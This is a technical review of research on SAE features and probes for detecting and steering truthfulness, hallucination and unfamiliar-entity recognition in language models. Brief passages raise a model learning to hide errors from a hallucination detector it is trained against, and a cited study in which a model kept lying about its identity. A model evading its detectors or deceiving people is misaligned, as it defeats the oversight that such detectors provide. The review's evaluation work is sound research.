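Experiments with probes suggest that models represent truth partly along a general direction and partly along directions specific to one kind of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked on the others, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on lies that agree with a user's mistaken belief. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists.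 After removing several general directions from the activations, the researchers still found directions that worked well on one kind of statement but performed near chance on the rest.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the general and specific directions also had different effects on its answers to 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These changes are small, and the general direction may have done worse because its training data included the lies told to please users. Still, they suggest that a dictionary with only topic-specific truth features could contain directions the model uses, even if none of those features resembled a general truth probe.

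## Can changing these features make a model more truthful?

Steering with unknown-entity features makes a model decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. A change meant to make a model more truthful should produce more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and add refusals only where the model doesn't know the fact. The table shows three hypothetical changes to a model that is asked 100 questions.

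| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 40 | 50 | 10 | 44% |
| Declines at random | 20 | 25 | 55 | 44% |
| Declines where it lacks the fact | 40 | 15 | 45 | 73% |
| Also recalls more facts | 48 | 12 | 40 | 80% |

If a model declines half of all questions at random, it gives half as many wrong answers. A study that counted only wrong answers could then report 50% fewer hallucinations, even though the remaining answers would be no more reliable than before. Tahimic and Cheng's steering for correct code fails even a simple test of reliability, because it broke more solutions than it fixed.

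### Entity features in a 27-billion-parameter model

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, Vicentino looked for Ferrando and colleagues' entity features in Qwen3.6-27B and checked whether changing them improves the model's answers. Qwen3.6-27B has about ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. According to Vicentino's project, OpenInterp, the dictionary has about 65,000 features and was trained on 200 million tokens.

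As in Gemma, the signal that separates known from unknown names was strongest in the middle layers. The best single feature did somewhat worse than two supervised directions:

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best feature, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Difference of means | 0.859 | not given |
| Linear probe, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |

Vicentino treats the feature and the probe as statistically indistinguishable because their intervals overlap. This overlap is weak evidence that they are equally good, because a paired comparison could still find a difference if both scored the same names.

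Steering with the best feature did not make the model any better at declining the right questions. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and compared the effect with that of removing 200 random features. The chosen set's effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond the random sets. On those figures alone, the experiment looks like a success. Vicentino also had Claude judge the answers to questions about known entities, however, and they had become worse:

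| Answers about known entities | Before | After removing 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The last row is the remainder, probably refusals and unclear replies. Vicentino concludes that the features belong to a circuit that causes hallucination when disturbed, and that they can't be used to adjust when the model declines to answer.

Outperforming random sets is also easier than it sounds, because a TopK dictionary leaves nearly all of its features at zero on any token. If 100 of 65,000 features are active, a random set of 200 contains only about 0.3 of them on average, so removing it usually does nothing. Much larger random sets contain more active features, which might explain why they had effects comparable to the chosen features in earlier work. A fairer control would use random features that are active on the same names.

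The fall in correct answers calls for some caution because the model got only 8% right to begin with. Either it recognised these names without knowing the facts in question, or the judge was strict. The sample may also have been small, since 8, 10 and 1 out of 13 round to 62%, 77% and 8%, though larger samples could give the same percentages. Still, the result doesn't suggest any improvement.

### Steering only when the evidence is missing

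A more selective method steers the model only when features linked to declining to answer are already active. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dr. No*, mainly on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They built unanswerable questions by swapping the image, asking about an object that wasn't in it, adding a false assumption or removing the correct answer from a list of options.

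To find features, they kept only the unanswerable questions on which the model had correctly chosen "Unanswerable" and the answerable ones it had got right. They then selected the features that best separated these two groups. Let $v_A$ be the sum of the unit-length directions of the three features most associated with declining, and $v_C$ the same for answering. The method changes the residual stream by

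$$x \leftarrow x + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the maximum force. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the activity of the declining features at the last token of the prompt. A question that leaves those features inactive therefore gets little or no push. The steering applies only while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes.

Hasanov and colleagues score the result in a way that comes close to the test at the start of this section. If $A$ is the success rate on answerable questions and $D$ the success rate on unanswerable ones, the harmonic mean is

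$$H = \frac{2AD}{A + D}.$$

A model that declines every question has $A = 0$, so it scores 0. A model that gets 60% of answerable questions right and declines 20% of unanswerable ones scores 0.30. If its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 55% and it declined 50% of unanswerable ones, it would score 0.52.

On the benchmark UNK-VQA, Hasanov and colleagues got a higher harmonic mean than methods that reject an answer when the model's output looks uncertain. On a second benchmark, steering helped most when the image or the answer options did not fit the question. It helped less when the correct option was missing. They also steered a small text-only model, Qwen3.5-2B, where the method worked best on math problems and poorly on questions that require combining several retrieved facts.

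This is the best evidence that dictionary features can help a model decline selectively, but it concerns information missing from an image or a prompt. A fact missing from the model's memory may affect its activations differently. The features may also represent the model's choice of the option "Unanswerable" more than the lack of evidence, since Hasanov and colleagues recorded them just before the model made that choice. And because the gate depends on the model already detecting a problem, it would do little about confident errors, such as saying that Obama was born in Chicago.

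Ardoin and colleagues also report that steering along their direction for questions about invented things changes the model's behaviour with minimal disruption. They found that direction with sparse principal component analysis, so their result provides little evidence about SAE features.

### Medical questions

A hackathon project also reduced hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by steering with one feature from Goodfire's dictionary. The model saw a multiple-choice medical question and a student's answer, and had to judge whether the answer was right. Steering cut the hallucination rate by about 6%, from a baseline of 26%. It's unclear whether that means six percentage points, for a new rate of about 20%, or 6% of the baseline, for a new rate of about 24%.

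The feature's label was "Medical imaging techniques and procedures", which has no obvious connection with truth or uncertainty. At some weaker settings, the same feature raised the hallucination rate to as much as 75%. Because the effect varies so much between settings, the best one may have done well by chance. The team did not report testing that setting on new questions or comparing the feature with random ones.

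The team had also found a feature that helped a classifier separate questions the model could answer from those it could not. The feature's label was about not recommending medical interventions, and steering with it only increased hallucinations. The classifiers were only about 60% accurate on a set split evenly between the two kinds of question.

The model's score on this task could also improve without any use of medical knowledge. If most of the students' answers are wrong, any change that makes the model disagree more often will raise its score. Separate error rates for right and wrong student answers would show whether this happened.

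### Suppressing "deception" features on TruthfulQA

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, report a much larger difference on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. They mainly studied whether prompting a model to focus on its own processing makes it more likely to claim subjective experience. In one of their four experiments, which tested whether such claims are role-play, they used TruthfulQA to check whether the features that affected the claims also affected factual answers.

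One experiment steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features whose labels mention deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In the combined version, each trial drew two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified all of them. Across 817 questions, a judge model rated 44% of answers truthful when the features were suppressed and 20% when they were amplified. Answers were truthful more often under suppression in 28 of the 29 question categories that allowed a comparison.

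The gap between suppression and amplification is large and consistent, but Berg and colleagues give no score for the unsteered model. Suppression made the model more truthful if the unsteered score would have been 30%, but if it would have been 50%, both changes made the model less truthful and amplification had the larger effect. The study also has no random-feature control.

The scoring adds to the uncertainty. The judge saw only the question and the model's response, not the benchmark's reference answers, and had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive". Neither label fits an honest mistake or "I don't know" well, so a rise in truthful ratings could partly reflect more cautious replies.

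Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may belong to a general direction for honesty. A simpler possibility is that amplifying role-play features makes the model answer in character, and some characters say false things. Their control experiment fits this explanation. On prompts that invite toxic replies, toxicity ratings averaged 1.00 out of 5 with the features suppressed and 2.05 with them amplified. Ratings for political bias rose from 1.35 to 1.90, while ratings for violent, sexual and self-harm content barely changed. Berg and colleagues see no systematic effect, and 20 trials per topic provide only weak evidence for either view.

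In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, the same model kept lying about its identity whether they turned such features up or down. The two tasks differ greatly, but if these features controlled honesty in general, changing them should have affected both.

### The cost to other abilities

Steering that corrects some of a model's answers can also make it worse at producing others. In an early example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini with a refusal feature made the model harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on several general benchmarks. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy also lowered performance, so the damage was not specific to refusal. It also led the model to claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

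Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured more systematically how much steering reduces performance. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates examples with and without it, and sets the features that distinguish them. Two Llama models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, while the researchers steered them towards 14 styles such as "concise" or "humorous". For comparison, the researchers also asked for each style in the prompt.

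| Model and measure | No style requested | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coherence out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coherence out of 5 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested style than prompting did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by nearly 18 percentage points and the larger model's by 12. The style "educational and accessible" had the worst result, reducing the smaller model's accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

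Some of this loss comes from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. None of the 14 styles was truthfulness, and weaker steering with hand-picked features might do less harm. Still, a method meant to reduce false statements must make up for these losses before it improves accuracy overall.

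Steering with features linked to reasoning did not help with hard problems either. Ma and colleagues took the three features of Gemma 3 12B that best separated reasoning from ordinary text and amplified them one at a time. Accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The test was small and used only one steering strength, and they do not regard steering as a reliable way to tell whether a feature represents reasoning.

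Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show in *Steering LLMs?* that choosing better features makes steering Gemma 2 9B more effective. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the sites, SAE steering then did as well on the benchmark AxBench as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. An earlier evaluation, which used labels written by a language model and one strength for all features, had found SAEs far behind. Prompting still did better than the improved steering.

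AxBench tests whether a model can work a topic such as baseball into its replies. A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the topic, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. The judge does not score factual accuracy. If the topic was philosophy, a fluent reply about Alan Turing and the Ninja Turtles could earn full marks as long as it mentioned philosophy naturally. The result therefore shows that features can control subject matter, but it is not direct evidence about truthfulness. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model and see its main use in research.

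### Training a model against hallucination detectors

Researchers can also use what they read from a model's activations to train it, instead of changing the activations while it runs. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire with Google's Gemma 3 12B and report 58% fewer hallucinations in *Features as Rewards*. The study used supervised probes, not an SAE, to read its "features" from the activations, so it provides evidence about probes rather than SAE features.

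The probes combine activations from several tokens with learned weights, much like the stronger baseline in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison. Their labels come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims in Gemma's long answers with the help of web search. Four probes divide the work:

1. The first marks the stretches of text that contain a checkable claim.
2. The second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
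3. When it flags one, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. The third probe grades the retractions.
4. The fourth grades the corrections.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In this training, the reward for a retraction or correction is the probe's grade multiplied by legibility and relevance scores from the original Gemma. Using Gemini with web search as the grader for the first 300 training steps would have cost about \$344,000, compared with \$3,800 for the probes.

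The 58% applies to a whole system, in which the probes keep running after training and Gemma writes 32 candidate fixes for each flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model writes fewer | 10% |
| Fixes placed in the text prevent later ones | 35% |
| Fixes resolve the flagged claims, on balance | 13% |

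The preventive effect, the largest part of the improvement, does not depend entirely on the training. Goodfire's own account of the work, *Features as Rewards*, puts this effect at 24.9% when the untrained Gemma writes the fixes. A visible correction may stop the model from building further claims on the error, and may also make the rest of the answer more cautious.

Without the probes, the trained model hallucinates 10% less. This smaller reduction comes closest to meeting the test for truthfulness, because the model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before training (an average of 63.4, compared with 63.6), so the grader must have accepted more of them. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which suggests that the answers had not become noticeably vaguer. With fixes in the text, the number of claims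 fell by 7% to 59.1, far too little to account for the 58% reduction.

Many errors still get through. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the system corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. So out of every 100 hallucinations, the system corrects about 12 and retracts about 20. Retracting a false claim is better than leaving it in place, but it doesn't supply the right fact.

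Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results, so the system could have scored well by learning Gemini's mistakes. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this. Most other benchmark scores changed by a point or less, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated fixes produced degenerate text.

Training against a detector also risks teaching the model to hide errors from it. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing its text. After 360 training steps, they found no sign of evasion: the reward probes worked just as well for selecting fixes when run on the trained model's own activations. The team does not rule out evasion with longer training.

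## How much of the evidence could be an artefact of the method?

A search through a large dictionary always returns a best feature, even if none of the features is related to truth. The top feature may score well by chance, or because it responds to the format of the test. Training the dictionary from a different random seed could also have produced different features.

### How high can luck score?

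Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and one set of *Gemma Scope* dictionaries has 16,384 residual-stream features for each, so a search of every layer covers 425,984 features. Suppose that each fires at random on 30% of examples and that there are 50 examples in each class. A feature's separation score then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.092 .$$

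The highest of 425,984 independent scores would be about 4.6 standard deviations above zero, or 0.42. A feature with that score might fire on 51% of false statements and 9% of true ones, which looks like a real but imperfect detector.

This calculation overstates the danger. Most features fire on far fewer than 30% of examples, and among features that fire at random on 1% of examples, the highest score would be only about 0.12. Many features are also correlated, so the search has fewer independent chances of finding a high score by luck than there are features. With a larger sample of 1,000 examples per class, the highest score would be only 0.09 even among features that fire 30% of the time.

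Ferrando and colleagues rate each feature by its lowest score across four types of name, which further reduces the risk of choosing a feature by chance. With 50 examples per class for each type, this rule would cut the highest score expected by chance from 0.42 to about 0.16. They also tested the chosen features on new names, so chance is a poor explanation for their entity features. Chance is a more serious worry for features that researchers found with a few dozen prompts.

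Testing on new examples can reveal that a single feature did well by luck, but a researcher reporting a hundred features also needs to know how many are likely to be false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false finds among the selected features.

The method generates an artificial copy of each feature. The copy has the same correlations with the other features, but it adds no information about the labels. A single classifier receives all the real features and all the copies, and each real feature $j$ gets a score

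$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight in the classifier and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its copy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that score below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones score above $t$. The method selects features above the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q ,$$

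where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar tried this on the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences, using Pythia 70M, a very small language model, and a rate of 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, although SAE features are never negative and are usually zero. The test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so it could have missed informative features that are rarely active. A feature can fail the test because a similar feature already supplies its information, so some of the 75% that failed may carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that none do.

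Neither the knockoff test nor testing on new examples from the same dataset removes a confound. If the wrong answers in the dataset are longer than the right ones, a feature that responds to length will pass the knockoff test and score just as well on the new examples.

### An audit of features that predict wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have many such confounds, since a feature might respond to the letter B or to the wording of the instructions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in the 1B and 4B versions of Google's Gemma 3. The study took questions from eight datasets, including TruthfulQA, HaluEval, MMLU and FEVER, and gave each question lettered options. It used three prompt formats and several option orders for each question, producing nearly 1.5 million prompts.

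Classifiers using up to 1,000 SAE features predicted which answers were wrong. Their average AUROC was 0.715 with features from the last token of the prompt, 0.662 with features from the answer options and 0.569 with features from the question. The last-token results ranged from 0.630 on FEVER to 0.865 on HaluEval.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then screened the features for four possible artefacts:

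- **Option letter:** how much the feature's activity depends on which letter is correct, with the question and format unchanged.
- **Prompt format:** how much it depends on the format, with the question and the order of the options unchanged.
- **Answer order:** how much it changes when the options move.
- **Text:** its strongest association with length, topic or wording.

They converted each measurement into a percentile among the features tested in the same setting. A feature's risk is the highest of its four percentiles, and they rejected features whose risk exceeded 0.80 in any setting used to select them.

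The risk is a feature's rank, not the probability that it is contaminated. Each screen fails the fifth of features above the 80th percentile, so between 20% and 80% of features must fail in any one setting, even if the format hardly affects any of them. The share depends on how much the four failing groups overlap. The screen might also reject a real uncertainty feature, because a model knows more about some topics than others and its uncertainty should vary with the topic.

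The screen, together with requirements on how often and how consistently a feature was useful, left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. From the best 300, the researchers picked 55 whose directions had a clear effect on the scores of the answer letters. They changed one feature at a time on up to ten test questions where it was most active, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The table counts the answers that flipped. The margin is the score of the correct letter minus that of the strongest wrong letter.

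| Position changed | Features | Trials | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Last token | Selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Last token | Random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
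| Last token | HalluSAE method | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

Changing the selected features in the question and the options corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features. The difference is statistically reliable, but the changes made as many right answers wrong as they corrected. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of feature and prompt, because each combination had five trials. The margin moved in both directions, and its average change was close to zero. The direction of a selected feature's effect was not detectably more consistent than a random feature's when the prompt format or the order of the options changed.

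The last row of the table comes from an adapted version of HalluSAE, the detector that outperformed its baselines on Gemma 2 9B. Of the 711 features this version used, 95.5% failed the artefact screen in every setting where it used them, which is a high share even for a relative score. However, these features were active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected features. Frequently active features are more likely to fail the text screen, because rare firing limits a feature's correlation with properties such as text length.

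HalluSAE's rule for choosing features added very little when an audit tested an adapted version of the detector. The adapted detector predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, while classifiers using randomly chosen active features reached 0.761. The result may not apply to the original detector, because the audit used smaller models and a different task and left out the stage that chooses layers.

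The audit is good evidence that a truth-related feature can predict a wrong answer without being able to correct it. We should expect this of an uncertainty feature, since making a model less uncertain does not give it the missing fact. The audit is less relevant to entity features, which Ferrando and colleagues found on names, with no lettered options present. Steering with the unknown-entity feature also affected refusals far more than any of the audit's changes affected answers.

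### Would a random dictionary do as well?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether trained SAEs contain the features a model really uses. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active far more often than others, as in real models. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. TopK recovered 43%.

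In the artificial test, the SAEs recovered mostly the directions that were active most often. A feature for a particular kind of false claim would probably be rare, so an SAE could miss it. But the entity features are also rarely active, and searches found them, so we can't use the test to predict which features a real dictionary will miss. The results also depend on the type of SAE and the data. When all directions were equally frequent, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, while another, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200.

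Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at or kept near their random starting values. In one version the decoder directions could not change, and in another they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A third version fixed the encoder and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries. The third column is the accuracy of the single best feature at recognising concepts such as professions and languages, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how well changing the features edits one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without affecting others.

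| Dictionary | Variance explained | Best single feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Labels written by a language model predicted when a feature would fire almost as accurately for the dictionary with a nearly fixed decoder (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

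The abstract's claim that the random versions match trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of the best single feature and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. The random versions are also only partly random. When only the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, which is what matters for detection. A "nearly fixed" decoder direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point, so it can learn too. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

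The tests also vary in quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a standard set of SAE benchmarks repeatedly on the same dictionary. On the single-feature test, two scores from single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A version with 113 datasets needed a difference of only 0.004. Some close results may therefore reflect imprecise tests.

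These benchmarks don't measure truth or familiarity, but a random dictionary could also produce a fairly good detector for those. Suppose that activations for known and unknown names differ by three standard deviations along one direction, and that activations vary equally across the dimensions they occupy. If they occupy all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the best of 425,984 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the direction that separates the names, and an AUROC of 0.58. If they occupy only 100 dimensions, the best would have a cosine of about 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.82. The 100-dimension case may be more realistic, because Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in their truth data from Llama 3.3 70B.

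An AUROC of about 0.8, such as Vicentino's best feature reached in Qwen3.6-27B, is therefore weak evidence that training the autoencoder isolated the concept. If the score holds on new names, it is still good evidence that the model's activations distinguish the two groups. Running the same search on a dictionary with a random encoder would show how much training contributed.

### Would another training run find the same feature?

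Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. For Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these single-SAE features had clear and accurate labels.

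Feature stability depends on the type of SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With JumpReLU, the type used in *Gemma Scope*, 60% to 62% were stable and 3% to 5% were unstable. The criterion for matching features was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions, and its cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

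The unstable features fired less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so each dictionary seems to divide that region differently. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic labels for the features could still score well. Stability is therefore a useful check on features that look interpretable.

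However, important features do not always reappear when an SAE is trained again. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much removing them harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run. This happened because a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in the activations, and each run reconstructed it from a different set of features. Training the SAEs without that direction largely solved the problem. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where no direction dominates as strongly, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match even without this correction.

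These studies did not examine entity features, so it is unknown whether another training run would produce the same ones. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries from a different team. This is better evidence than finding a similar feature in neighbouring layers of one Gemma model, because every *Gemma Scope* SAE started from the same random seed, according to Paulo and Belrose. Variation between runs also weakens negative results, because if a search of one dictionary finds no general feature for false claims, another dictionary for the same layer might still contain one.

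### What a sound claim should pass

Changing a feature may have unexpected effects even if the feature is stable and predicts errors. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that the statistics used to find a feature do not, in general, determine the effect of changing it. The paper also compares two ways of predicting the effect of removing a feature in four models, including Gemma 2 2B. Gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe that related the feature's activity to the output was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because it used only the last token and often predicted no change. Using gradients to choose features for an intervention therefore takes little compute, but the predictions failed for most features at five times their maximum activation. Steering experiments often use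 values in this range, so researchers still need to measure the effects directly.

A claim that a feature detects falsehood, uncertainty or unfamiliar names should pass these checks:

1. The feature works on new examples, including some from a different source, after the researchers have fixed the layer, the feature and the threshold.
2. Its score is well above the best score from the same search with shuffled labels.
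3. It outperforms simple alternatives, such as text length, randomly chosen active features and always giving the more common answer, which the feature for failing code did not. If the claim is about practical use, it should also match a well-tuned linear probe.
4. It follows the meaning when the wording changes. A feature for false claims should respond correctly to negated sentences, reordered options and questions where the correct reply changes from Yes to No.
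5. The same search does worse on a dictionary with a random encoder.
6. Another training run produces a feature that behaves in the same way on the same examples, whether or not its direction is similar.

A claim that the model uses the feature needs two more:

7. Changing the feature within its natural range affects the answers more than equally large changes to random features that are active on the same tokens.
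8. The effect is specific. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show why this matters: removing the attention heads and MLPs identified for one task often harmed other tasks almost as much. For an unknown-entity feature, a researcher could check whether removing it reduces refusals about unfamiliar names but leaves refusals of harmful requests unchanged.
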